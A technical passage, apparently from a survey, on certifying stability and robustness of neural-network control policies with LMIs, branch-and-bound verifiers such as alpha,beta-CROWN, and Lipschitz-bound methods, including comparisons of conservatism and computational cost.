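$$\pi(x) - \pi^*(\hat x) = \big[\pi(x) - \pi(\hat x)\big] + \big[\pi(\hat x) - \pi^*(\hat x)\big].$$

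By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals the policy's derivative at some intermediate point times $x - \hat x$. The second bracket, the error left over from training, is the sum of a linear part and a bounded remainder. A dissipation inequality over the possible derivatives then bounds the gain from the reference signals to the deviation.

For a simulated one-joint robot arm whose policy has 13 $\tanh$ neurons, Zenati and Aouf report a bound of 0.04009. This bound and their published derivatives cannot both be correct. Near the rest position, gravity pulls the arm back with a coefficient of 10, but the derivatives imply that the policy pushes it away with a coefficient of 11.21. The rest position would then be unstable, and no finite bound could hold.

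They also draw a band around the reference trajectory and conclude from the energy bound that the arm always stays inside it. The energy bound does not imply this in continuous time, because a deviation of 1 rad that lasts 0.0001 seconds contributes only 0.01 to the norm. Guaranteeing such a band requires a bound on the peak deviation, a quantity the paper also defines.

### The scope of the guarantee

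A robust certificate covers every plant in the described set, but solving the LMI does not show whether the real plant belongs to that set. For example, Yin and colleagues state a friction coefficient of 0.5 for the pendulum, whereas both later pendulum papers use 0.05 with the same policy. Each certificate holds only for the friction used to compute it, and a small tilt doubles in 0.18 seconds at the lower value, compared with about half a second at the higher one.

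The proofs with hard IQCs also assume that the uncertain block starts at rest. For example, a delay line must start empty, and a flexible part must not already be vibrating. If initially stored energy can lower the sum in the IQC by at most $b$, then $V$ can rise to $V(0) + b$, and only starting states with $V(0) \le 1 - b$ remain certified.

The model must also include sampling and estimation. Yin and colleagues prove convergence for a pendulum that advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. Any difference between this model and the continuous motion of a real pendulum would have to go into $\Delta$. Their policy also reads the exact state. If the policy reads only some measurements, they replace $x$ with $Cx$ in the first layer. If a filter estimates the state, its equations must be added to the plant's. Persistent sensor noise prevents exact convergence, so the appropriate guarantee is a bound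 on the gain. All the experiments in this section are simulations, so none tests these assumptions on a physical machine.

A common alternative is to draw masses, lengths and gains at random and simulate the policy with each draw. This gives a failure rate for the chosen distribution, and it works with contact forces or camera images for which nobody has a useful quadratic inequality. But it tests only the kinds of variation programmed into the simulator. In the delayed loop of the previous section with $c = 0.945$, simulations with constant gains drawn between 0 and 1 would never show the oscillation that the switching gain causes.

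## How conservative the certificates are

Unless P equals NP, no efficient stability test can be exact for every neural policy. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Solvers handle LMIs in polynomial time, so under the same assumption, LMI tests of moderate size must fail to certify some stable loops. The hardness result doesn't show how conservative a test is on a particular loop, so that has to be measured.

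### What to compare a certificate with

The simplest way to measure conservatism is to simulate the closed loop from a fine grid of starting states and compare the states that lead to convergence with the certified set. The gap shows how conservative the method is overall, but not which of its steps causes the conservatism.

Exact tests exist for a few loops, including those with a linear plant and one saturated input, where an exact criterion determines whether an ellipsoid is invariant. On Cunis and Pfifer's saturated loop, the local sector test certified only 28 percent of the area obtained by a method based on this criterion, even though the loop has no neural network and only one nonlinear component.

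One can also run two verifiers on the same loop with the same Lyapunov function $V$, so that any difference in their results comes from how each checks that $V$ decreases. If a gradient-based search for a state that violates the decrease condition (an attack) finds one where $V \le \rho$, no verifier can certify that level set with that $V$. When the largest certified level is close to the smallest falsified level, the certified level cannot be raised much without changing $V$.

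### Where the loss arises

Replacing functions with constraints can make a certificate very conservative when several components are nonlinear at once. Suppose gravity exerts at most 0.736 Nm on a pendulum and the motor delivers up to 0.75 Nm. At full torque, the motor can hold the pendulum at any angle. But if separate sectors describe gravity and the motor's saturation for angles up to $\bar\theta$, they allow gravity to act at its full slope, as $0.736\,\theta$, while the motor delivers only the fraction of its command that it delivers at $\bar\theta$, which gives $0.75\,\theta/\bar\theta$. The motor torque then exceeds the gravity torque only if $\bar\theta$ is below 1.02 rad, about 58 degrees. This combination never occurs on the actual pendulum, because gravity has its full slope only near the upright position, where the motor does not saturate.

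A test with constant multipliers and a quadratic $V$ cannot use this fact, because its inequalities still hold when all the signals are scaled by the same factor. For example, if $v$ and $w$ satisfy a sector bound, so do $0.01v$ and $0.01w$. The test therefore has to allow for the worst gain at the edge of the region even right next to the equilibrium.

A quadratic $V$ limits the certified region to an ellipsoid. How much this matters depends on the loop, as the two PID settings showed earlier. Newton and Papachristodoulou combined a more flexible $V$ with a more exact plant description for a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, controlled by a policy with four ReLU neurons. With a fourth-degree polynomial $V$ and the exact cubic spring force, they proved global stability. When they linearized the plant and bounded the cubic term by a sector, they could prove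 stability only within a circle of radius 0.2.

Verifying a condition over a box can also shrink the certified region. Many verifiers can only check a condition on a given box, so earlier work first proved that $V$ decreases everywhere in the box and then took the largest level set that fits inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give the example of the loop $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k)$ in two dimensions. Every trajectory that starts in the square $[-1,1]^2$ stays there and converges, but with $V = |x|^2$ the procedure certifies only the unit disk.

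To fix this, Yang and colleagues require only that, for every state in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ decreases and the next state stays in the box. The certified region is then the part of the box where $V < \rho$, which can extend to the box's boundary. The change had a much larger effect on a planar quadrotor with six states. They obtained a certified controller for it, whereas under the older condition attacks kept finding violations during training and left them with no controller to certify.

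The optimizer also searches only among the multipliers it is given. Polynomial multipliers recovered most of the loss on Cunis and Pfifer's loop, and constraints with memory enlarged the certified region of the lane-keeping car.

Not every loop has these losses. In the scalar loop with one neuron, the local sector test found the entire region of attraction.

### Checking the functions themselves

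A verifier can avoid the constraints by working with the actual functions. The program α,β-CROWN does this for conditions of the form $F(x) > 0$ on a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. The program breaks $F$ down into elementary operations such as sums, sines and activation functions. On the given box, it encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these into one linear lower bound:

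$$F(x) \ge a^\top x + b \quad\text{for all } x \text{ in the box}.$$

A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, which is easy to find. If that minimum is positive, the proof for this box is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*. The bounds become tighter because curves are closer to straight lines on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

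For a stability proof, $F(x)$ is $V(x)$ minus the value of $V$ one step later. The sector test failed on the earlier loop with the unstable plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$ and two ReLU neurons. If we split the interval $[-1,1]$ at zero, both neurons are exactly linear on each half, and the next state is $0.5x$. With $V = x^2$, this gives $F(x) = 0.75x^2$, so a single split removes all the conservatism that the sector bounds introduced.

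However, $F(0) = 0$, so no box that contains the equilibrium can have a positive lower bound. The program has to exclude a small neighbourhood of zero or allow a small tolerance there. The proof also covers only the interval that was split, whereas the proof with ReLU-specific constraints established global stability for this loop.

### A pendulum under both tests

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak compared the two approaches on one feedback loop. The plant is a pendulum with the mass and length that Yin and colleagues used, and its motor torque is limited to 0.75 Nm. The controller has eight ReLU neurons and two internal states, which together with the pendulum's two states give the closed loop four.

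The first of two specifications limits the gain from a disturbance torque (at most 0.075 Nm) to the pendulum's angle and velocity. The second requires stability when the actuator error is at most 25 percent of the command. In both cases, the certificate consists of a storage function $V$ (a generalized Lyapunov function) and a level set of $V$ that no trajectory leaves. The initial controller and its $V$ came from an LMI design that ignored the torque limit.

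| What certifies the region | Gain bound: area | Gain bound: time | Robust stability: area | Robust stability: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and $V$ | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained $V$ | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained $V$ and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The areas are in rad·rad/s, since one axis is an angle and the other an angular velocity. The times include training.

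The first two rows differ only in the method of checking. For the gain bound, the area grows by a factor of 51. Both rows use the same quadratic $V$, so the regions are scaled copies of each other, and the larger is about seven times as long in every direction. For example, if the ellipse were three times as long in velocity as in angle, the LMI would certify starting angles up to 7 degrees from upright, and α,β-CROWN up to about 53.

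The attack could not falsify areas up to about 8.2 either, so α,β-CROWN certified almost all of the area that can be proved with this $V$. The LMI certified 2 percent of it. This loss comes from describing the sine, the saturation and the neurons by constraints, and the experiment does not separate their shares. The controller has only eight neurons, while both the sine and the saturation are strongly nonlinear over the larger region, so the plant may well account for more of the loss than the network.

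The third row keeps the controller and replaces the quadratic $V$ with a trained one. Its area is 10.8, so the quadratic $V$ missed at least 24 percent of the region where the specification holds. The last row also changes the controller, so the increase to 12.5 reflects a better loop and a certificate trained for it, not just a less conservative proof.

The areas are projections of four-dimensional sets, so an angle and velocity count as certified if they belong to the set for *some* internal state of the controller. An engineer who always starts the controller at zero can rely only on the slice of the set where the internal state is zero, which may be smaller. The ratios also depend on the number of dimensions. The first two regions for the gain bound differ in four-dimensional volume by a factor of about 2,600.

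### How the training works

The trained storage function is a quadratic form multiplied by a correction from a neural network $\psi$:

$$V(x) = x^\top P x\,\big(1 + a\tanh(\psi(x) - \psi(0))\big).$$

The correction changes the quadratic form by at most a fraction $a$, which is 0.5 for the gain bound and 0.25 for robust stability, so $V$ stays positive away from the equilibrium. The level sets of $V$ no longer have to be ellipsoids.

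Training starts from the LMI's $P$ and controller, with no correction. In each round, the algorithm draws random states, disturbances and actuator errors, and runs attacks to find points that violate the specification. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the violations. A second objective enlarges the region by pulling chosen states near its initial edge into the level set. When attacks find no violations for several rounds, the algorithm simulates the loop from a larger box and extends the training domain to cover the trajectories that converge.

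The proof comes only after training, when α,β-CROWN checks the fixed controller and storage function $V$ at different levels $\rho$ and keeps the largest level it can verify. For the jointly trained pair, attacks found no counterexample in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier certified a region of area 12.5. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak attribute the difference to the verifier's linear bounds, which are looser for the more complicated $V$.

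### What the larger region costs

Solving the LMI took about two seconds, while the other three methods took between 9 and 115 minutes on a powerful graphics card. The two seconds probably cover a single choice of local sectors. The full LMI search varied the ranges on which the sectors for the sine and the saturation hold, with up to about 1,300 combinations at the stated resolution, so it may have taken far longer.

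The α,β-CROWN proof excludes a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin in the combined space of states, disturbances and errors. For robust stability, it can therefore show that trajectories get close to the upright position, but not that they settle there. A separate local proof could cover the excluded ball, and an LMI is well suited to this because the sectors are narrow near the equilibrium.

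The method also needs a box that contains the whole level set. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak estimate this box from sampled points and add a small margin. If the samples miss a part of the set that extends outside the box, the verifier never checks that part, so the certificate depends on an unproven step. The formula for $V$ gives a box that is guaranteed to contain the set. With $a = 0.5$, $V$ is at least half of $x^\top Px$, so every state with $V \le \rho$ satisfies $x^\top Px \le 2\rho$. A box around this ellipsoid therefore contains the level set, but it is larger than the estimated box and would take longer to verify.

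Branch and bound still needs quadratic constraints to describe uncertainty such as the 25 percent actuator error. This error can be any function of the command within the bound, rather than a fixed unknown number, and only a constraint can describe all such functions. If $v$ is the command and $w$ the error, the 2026 paper writes $w = 0.25\,\tilde w\,v$ and lets the verifier treat $\tilde w \in [-1,1]$ as another input. This works for constraints that hold at every instant. The paper leaves integral quadratic constraints, which Yin and colleagues use for unmodelled dynamics and delays, to future work.

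### How far one pendulum generalizes

The factor of 51 falls to 7.6 for robust stability with the same pendulum, controller and initial $V$, so it is not a general measure of how conservative LMIs are. It may be larger with a persistent disturbance partly because a small region has to contain the disturbance's effect, and a push of 0.075 Nm is large for a region a few degrees wide. The requirement that the state never leave the region is probably harder to meet than the gain bound of 100, which would allow a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in the combined angle and velocity under a constant disturbance of maximum size.

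The LMI in this comparison used a fixed $P$ from a design without a torque limit, whereas the test of Yin and colleagues solves for $P$ and the multipliers together. Fixing $P$ makes the comparison between the first two rows clean, but an LMI with a free $P$ might have certified more than 0.16.

A loop with a linear plant and a larger network could give quite different results. The spacecraft example from the section on the small-gain test is closer to that case, but it compares upper bounds on a gain with each other, not with the true value. None of these studies includes a comparison like the pendulum's for policies with dozens of neurons. The pendulum shows that the loss can be very large when the plant is strongly nonlinear, which is also when engineers are most likely to want a neural policy.

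### Other verifiers and their limits

Sum-of-squares methods represent polynomial plants and ReLU neurons exactly, and unlike branch and bound, they can prove global stability. Detailleur and colleagues used such a method with a fourth-degree $V$ to certify a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping and a bounded control force. However, these methods only handle functions that polynomial conditions can describe or enclose. Yang and colleagues point out that this excludes a lidar sensor, which measures distances along rays. The programs also grow quickly. For the Duffing oscillator with a four-neuron controller, Newton and Papachristodoulou could not complete the global proof in discrete time because the program was too big.

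Mixed-integer programming describes a ReLU neuron with a variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, its output $w$ satisfies

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le h\,z, \qquad w \le v - l\,(1 - z).$$

These conditions give $w = v$ when $z = 1$ and $w = 0$ when $z = 0$, so the description is exact. The solver searches over the values of $z$ and solves linear problems during the search. The plant must also be piecewise linear. For a pendulum, this means approximating the sine, and the proof then applies only to the approximate model unless the approximation error is bounded separately.

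Yang and colleagues compared running times on controllers and Lyapunov functions that an earlier mixed-integer method had produced, so both verifiers worked on the same models.

| System | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer method |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 129 s | 448 s |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 217 s | 1935 s |

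On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up. For the aircraft, Yang and colleagues found that the earlier implementation had skipped parts of the box. They used the same incomplete box to keep the times comparable, so neither time in the last row is for a full certificate. When they corrected the earlier implementation, it failed to verify the aircraft. Even an exact method's certificate is reliable only if the code is correct and, when the box is estimated from samples, if that estimate is correct too.

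Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) search for a state that violates the stability condition or prove that none exists. They accept general nonlinear functions but slow down sharply as the formulas get more complicated. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends α,β-CROWN to continuous time and reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a well-known SMT solver.

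The same paper reports certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier learning methods. The controllers and Lyapunov functions differ as well as the verifiers, so these ratios do not measure how conservative a verifier is. The volume ratio also grows with the number of states, even if the region is stretched by the same factor in each direction. In six dimensions, a ratio of 150,000 would mean a region about seven times as long in each direction, which is about the same stretch as the pendulum's ratio of 51 in two dimensions.

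Huan Zhang, who helped develop α,β-CROWN, co-wrote that paper, the work by Yang and colleagues, and the tutorial by Li and colleagues. The tutorial's criticism that other solvers scale poorly and make little use of graphics processors therefore comes from a competitor, although the running times above support the criticism for the larger systems.

Other groups are trying to tighten the bounds on each box. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes interval methods for giving useless bounds on large domains and uses the network's smoothness instead. If the second derivatives of $F$ have norm at most $H$, Taylor's theorem gives a lower bound around the centre $c$ of a box:

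$$F(x) \ge F(c) + \nabla F(c)^\top(x - c) - \tfrac{H}{2}|x - c|^2.$$

The error shrinks with the square of the box's size, so fewer splits may be enough. The approach needs smooth activation functions and a good bound $H$.

All methods that split the state space become slow as the number of states grows. Yang and colleagues needed 33 seconds to verify their own pendulum controller and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor with six states. Their largest example, a quadrotor that estimates its state from lidar measurements, has eight dimensions counting the estimation errors and took 8.9 hours. They name dimension as the main remaining obstacle. An LMI test does not split the state space, so it may still be the only practical test for a plant with dozens of states, even if it certifies a small part of the true region.

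## How the cost grows with network size

The computation an LMI test requires depends more on the number of neurons and the kind of constraint that describes them than on the number of states. For the lane-keeping car, changing only the constraints raised the solution time from under a second to 35 minutes.

### Counting the unknowns

The solver looks for a Lyapunov matrix $P$ and multipliers. Pauli and colleagues list how many multipliers each class of constraints needs for a policy with $n$ neurons. The last column below shows the counts their formulas give for 64 neurons in two equal layers. The Zames–Falb rows use one earlier and one later time step.

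| Constraints on the neurons | Multipliers | For 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sector, one weight per neuron | $n$ | 64 |
| Sector, full-block | $n(2n+1)$ | 8,256 |
| Sector and slope, full-block | $2n(4n+1)$ | 32,896 |
| Zames–Falb, each neuron separately | $3n$ | 192 |
| Zames–Falb, coupled within each layer | $3\sum_i n_i^2$ | 6,144 |
| Zames–Falb, fully coupled | $3n^2$ | 12,288 |

A full-block multiplier puts a weight on every product of two neuron signals instead of one weight on each neuron's own inequality. It requires more computation than the number of weights suggests, because the solver must also ensure that the resulting constraint holds for every combination of neuron gains within their sectors, including all $2^{64}$ extreme ones. Pauli and colleagues leave more scalable versions of these multipliers to future work.

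Constraints with memory also enlarge $P$, which must cover the filter's states as well as the plant's. A matrix $P$ for $s$ states has $s(s+1)/2$ unknowns. The filter for the general Zames–Falb constraints stores the input and output of each neuron for every step of memory, so with 64 neurons each step adds 128 states. For the pendulum, $P$ grows from 3 unknowns without memory to 8,515 with one step and 74,691 with three.

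The lane-keeping car example shows how much computation this takes in practice. Pauli and colleagues solved each problem with the commercial solver MOSEK on a notebook with an i7 processor, and published the total number of unknowns and the solution time. The split between $P$ and the other unknowns is a reconstruction that matches all three published totals exactly.

| Constraints | States covered by $P$ | Unknowns in $P$ | All unknowns | Time |
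|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 7 | 28 | 98 | 0.88 s |
| With causal multipliers | 71 | 2,556 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| With acausal multipliers | 135 | 9,180 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

The car model has four states, and the other three in the first row presumably come from the description of the uncertain actuator. In the last two rows, more than 90 percent of the unknowns belong to $P$. Using multipliers with fewer unknowns would reduce the computation only slightly here, since most of it comes from the filter. Each time is for a single SDP, but the search for the best box size solves a series of them.

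### Why interior-point solvers slow down

An interior-point solver starts inside the set of feasible solutions and approaches the optimum in a few dozen steps, almost regardless of the problem's size. But each step takes more computation as the problem grows, because the solver must set up a system of linear equations with one equation for every unknown. The coefficient for each pair of unknowns measures how the two interact in the linear matrix inequality (LMI), and computing it involves matrices as large as the LMI.

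Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, give the cost for a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ unknowns as proportional to

$$a^3 + a^2b^2.$$

With one weight per neuron and a small plant, both $a$ and $b$ grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so the computation grows with the fourth power of that number. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the computation by 16. With a filter, $b$ grows with the square of the number of neurons because of $P$, so the computation grows with the sixth power and doubling multiplies it by 64. For the car, the formula predicts that switching from causal to acausal multipliers increases the computation by a factor of about 25, and the measured factor is 17.

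Memory can become the limit before running time does. For 9,442 unknowns, the system of equations has 89 million coefficients, which take up about 0.7 GB. For the 32,896 multipliers of the combined full-block class, the coefficients would take up 8.7 GB, not counting those added by the unknowns in $P$.

ReLU constraints with memory are computationally demanding. By the formulas of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, 64 neurons and one step of memory require roughly 25,000 multipliers, nearly all with their own sign constraint. In their 2026 example, which has two neurons, the average solution time rose from 0.46 seconds without memory to 1.34 seconds with three steps. Slope constraints with a one-step filter took 0.40 seconds and gave a better bound than grouped ReLU constraints over four time steps, which took 0.79 seconds. All the options are fast at this size, so the times are a poor guide to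 how long a policy with dozens of neurons would take.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

In a feedforward network, a neuron receives signals only from the layer before it. The matrix in LipSDP, the SDP that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, therefore has nonzero entries only within a layer and between neighbouring layers. A small matrix with the same pattern shows why this helps:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

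The quadratic forms of the two matrices on the right are never negative, so the quadratic form of their sum is never negative either. Checking this requires only two 2×2 blocks, but the solver must also find how to divide the middle entry between them, which adds an unknown.

Such a split exists for every positive semidefinite matrix whose pattern of nonzero entries is *chordal*. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and a line for each nonzero entry off the diagonal. It is chordal if every ring of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the ring. Xue and colleagues proved that LipSDP has such a pattern and replaced its large matrix inequality with blocks that each cover two adjacent layers, without changing the Lipschitz bound.

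In tests on random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons, run on a workstation with 125 GB of memory, the decomposition was much faster than the original SDP mainly for networks with more than 20 layers. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses the same idea to verify a network's outputs. Its solver, COSMO, also merges some of the blocks again, which can reduce computation when the blocks overlap so much that the additional unknowns add more work than the smaller blocks save. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) sets some multipliers in its own SDP to zero, which splits the matrix into blocks that do not overlap. For a feedforward network, this does not change the bound.

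Splitting the matrix into blocks helps less with control policies because they are usually shallow. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, the largest block has 64 rows, compared with 66 for the whole matrix.

In a closed loop, the plant connects the last layer back to the first. The chain of layers becomes a ring, so the sparsity pattern is no longer chordal. Including the plant's state in every block makes it chordal again. For a plant with four states and a policy with ten layers of 32 neurons, each block then has 68 rows, compared with 324 for the full matrix. With two hidden layers, the state and both layers are all connected to each other, so the matrix can't be split into smaller blocks.

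With filters, $P$ may contain a term for every pair of stored signals, so it connects neurons from all layers and the sparsity pattern disappears. Setting most of these terms to zero would restore the pattern, but it would also rule out some Lyapunov functions and make the test more conservative.

### Computing a Lipschitz bound one layer at a time

ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, also uses the chain structure of LipSDP. It eliminates one layer after another, much as one solves a system of equations by substitution. Let $W^1, W^2, \dots$ be the weight matrices and $\Lambda_i$ the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer $i$. Starting from $M_0 = I$, compute

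$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i\,W^iM_{i-1}^{-1}W^{i\top}\Lambda_i$$

for each hidden layer. If all these matrices are positive definite, a network with $n$ hidden layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, where $L^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W^{n+1}M_n^{-1}W^{(n+1)\top}$. Up to this point, the method is equivalent to the large SDP.

ECLipsE is approximate because it chooses the multipliers one at a time, whereas LipSDP chooses them all together. ECLipsE chooses $\Lambda_1$ with a small SDP that minimizes the largest eigenvalue of $W^2M_1^{-1}W^{2\top}$, then fixes it and moves on to $\Lambda_2$. Because each choice considers only the next layer, it may be slightly suboptimal for the whole network.

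A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no SDP. It sets $\Lambda_i = (2/\sigma_i)\,I$, where $\sigma_i$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W^iM_{i-1}^{-1}W^{i\top}$. This choice gives $M_i \succeq I/\sigma_i$, so $\sigma_{i+1} \le \sigma_i\,\|W^{i+1}\|^2$. By induction, the resulting Lipschitz bound is never larger than the product of the layer norms $\|W^i\|$.

The methods give different bounds for the earlier two-neuron network, whose output is $\phi(x) - \phi(x)$. The product of the norms is 2. The fast version of ECLipsE has $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\Lambda_1 = I$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt2$. ECLipsE itself gives a bound of 1, the same as LipSDP, because a network with a single hidden layer has only one set of multipliers to choose.

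Xu and Sivaranjani measured the following times for bounding the network alone, without a plant, on a laptop with 12 cores and 16 GB of memory. The networks had random weights and 80 ReLU neurons per hidden layer.

| Layers | LipSDP, one weight per neuron | LipSDP, one weight per layer | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 s | 9.8 s | 5.4 s | 0.009 s |
| 10 | 43.7 s | 17.8 s | 11.7 s | 0.024 s |
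| 20 | 303 s | 125 s | 28.5 s | 0.051 s |
| 30 | over 15 min | 393 s | 43.3 s | 0.056 s |

With 20 layers, LipSDP with one weight per neuron lowered the bound to 76.5 percent of the product of the norms. ECLipsE gave almost exactly the same bound in a tenth of the time, so choosing the multipliers one layer at a time barely loosened it. LipSDP with one weight per layer takes less computation, but it lowered the bound only to 87.8 percent, about half the improvement achieved with one weight per neuron. ECLipsE-Fast gave 88.1 percent.

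ECLipsE's computation time grows in proportion to the number of layers, while LipSDP's grows with the fourth power of that number. Both grow with the fourth power of the width. For 50 layers of 200 neurons, applying LipSDP to pieces of the network and multiplying their bounds took 1,378 seconds and gave a bound of 78.5 percent, while ECLipsE took 1,387 seconds and gave 77.3 percent. At 300 neurons per layer, both methods exceeded the 30-minute limit.

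ECLipsE-Fast computed a bound for a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds, but the bound was only 9 percent below the product of the norms. Whether that reduction helps a stability proof depends on how close the loop is to the small-gain limit. The test networks had random weights, and trained policies may behave differently.

### Local bounds and first-order solvers

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tightens the bound by considering only inputs within a given distance of a chosen point. This limits each neuron's input range, which narrows the bounds on its slope. The method then passes these narrower bounds to the next layer.

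They compared 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, for inputs within a distance of 1 from a point. The most accurate local variant was about as tight as LipSDP, and in some cases tighter, while its running time grew only linearly with depth. LipSDP's bound holds for all inputs, however, so it had more to prove. (The 2025 paper also calls LipSDP's cost exponential in depth, although the 2024 paper derives a fourth power.)

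As with local sectors, a stability proof can use such a local bound only together with an invariant set inside the region where the bound holds.

After solving each small SDP, the method also checks whether the computed multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality. If they don't, it uses a formula that always gives a valid solution. Any solver-based certificate needs this kind of check, because a solver can return a success status even when numerical errors leave the inequality slightly violated.

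First-order solvers avoid the large system of equations. COSMO, for example, alternates between solving a simpler linear problem and moving the current matrix to the nearest positive semidefinite one. Each step takes much less computation than an interior-point step, but the solver may need thousands of steps and usually stops at a lower accuracy. One can then use the result as a candidate and verify it separately.

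Graphics processors have so far given mixed results on this problem. LipDiff, a 2024 method, turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that machine-learning software can optimize by gradient steps. Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on two A100 processors as a baseline. For 20 layers of 80 neurons, it took 22 seconds and gave a bound 1.7 times the product of the norms. For 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was 2.6 million times the product. Since the best LipSDP bound cannot exceed the product of the norms, the optimization had not come close to converging. LipDiff's developers might have tuned it better than a competing group did.

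### Closed loops and the policies in use

A fast Lipschitz bound can be used directly in the small-gain test to certify a closed loop, but the proof is then as conservative as that test. Tests that keep an inequality for every neuron have mostly been applied to much smaller networks. Yin and colleagues' policies have 64 neurons, and the networks in Zhang and Xu (2025) are no larger. Wang and colleagues (2026) use a separate inequality for each of the 512 neurons in their spacecraft example, but that network only corrects a linear controller that already stabilizes the spacecraft.

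Policies for walking robots are not much larger than this. The default policy in legged_gym, training software from ETH Zurich, has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, 896 in total. Its activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, so the usual constraints apply. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 36 state variables, including the position, orientation and velocities of its body.

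With one weight per neuron, the closed-loop test would have about 1,560 unknowns and a matrix with 932 rows. A test of this size may well be practical, since a laptop solved a LipSDP problem with roughly 1,500 neurons in five minutes, although that problem's matrix was mostly zeros. The off-by-one constraint would add 896 states to the filter and raise the number of unknowns in $P$ to about 435,000, so the solver's system of equations would take up 1.5 terabytes.

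For a legged robot, network size is mainly an obstacle to the less conservative tests. The plant may be harder to handle than the network, since the forces change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and the proof needs quadratic constraints for those forces too.

The gap is much larger for policies that read camera images. OpenVLA, a 2024 policy that turns images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, has about 7 billion weights. Much of its computation happens in attention layers, which multiply signals together. A slope bound on individual neurons does not describe these products, so a faster solver alone would not make the tests applicable. The plant model would also have to include how the camera image depends on the robot's surroundings.

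Designers can sometimes avoid the SDP by choosing an architecture that satisfies the required bound for every setting of its weights. For an existing policy, they can use branch and bound instead. On each box, α,β-CROWN mostly multiplies matrices, which a graphics processor can do quickly even for a network with hundreds of neurons. A larger network still tends to have looser bounds, so it may need more boxes.

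The number of states matters much more. A proof that divides each axis into ten intervals uses 100 boxes for a plant with two states and 100 million for one with eight. For the walking robot with 36 states, cutting every axis in half once gives about 69 billion boxes, while a quadratic Lyapunov function for the same plant has only 666 unknowns.

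## Training a policy under a stability constraint

A policy that earns a high reward in training may still fail every test described so far, and a failed LMI does not show which weights to change. Several groups have therefore built the stability condition into training. This is difficult because the condition is convex only when the weights are fixed.

### Why joint design is not convex

The problem already arises with linear policies. Suppose a plant has two states and two inputs, and two linear policies give the closed-loop matrices

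$$M_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both loops are stable because each matrix has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Averaging the two policies also averages the matrices, and the averaged matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so the averaged policy makes the loop unstable. A set of stabilizing policies that is convex in the weights can therefore contain at most one of the two.

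In the matrix test, the upper right block is $A^\top PB_w + C^\top\Lambda$, where $B_w$ contains the policy's output weights and $C$ its input weights. If the weights are unknown, this block contains products of $P$ with the output weights and of $\Lambda$ with the input weights. The lower right block, $B_w^\top PB_w$, multiplies $P$ by the output weights on both sides. A solver can search over $P$ and $\Lambda$ for fixed weights, or over the weights for fixed $P$ and $\Lambda$, but searching over all of them at once is no longer an SDP.

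### A change of variables and its price

For a policy with one hidden layer and a separate linear path, $u = Kx + W^2\phi(W^1x)$, a change of variables removes the products. It begins with a *loop transformation*, which moves part of each neuron into the linear part of the loop. For neurons in the sector $[0,1]$, write the output as $w = \tfrac12(v + z)$. The new signal satisfies $|z_i| \le |v_i|$, and the loop becomes

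$$x(k+1) = (A + B\tilde K)\,x(k) + B\tilde W z(k), \qquad v(k) = W^1x(k),$$

with $\tilde K = K + \tfrac12W^2W^1$ and $\tilde W = \tfrac12W^2$. Now let $Q = P^{-1}$ and $R = \Lambda^{-1}$, and treat the products

$$L_1 = \tilde KQ, \qquad L_2 = \tilde WR, \qquad L_3 = W^1Q$$

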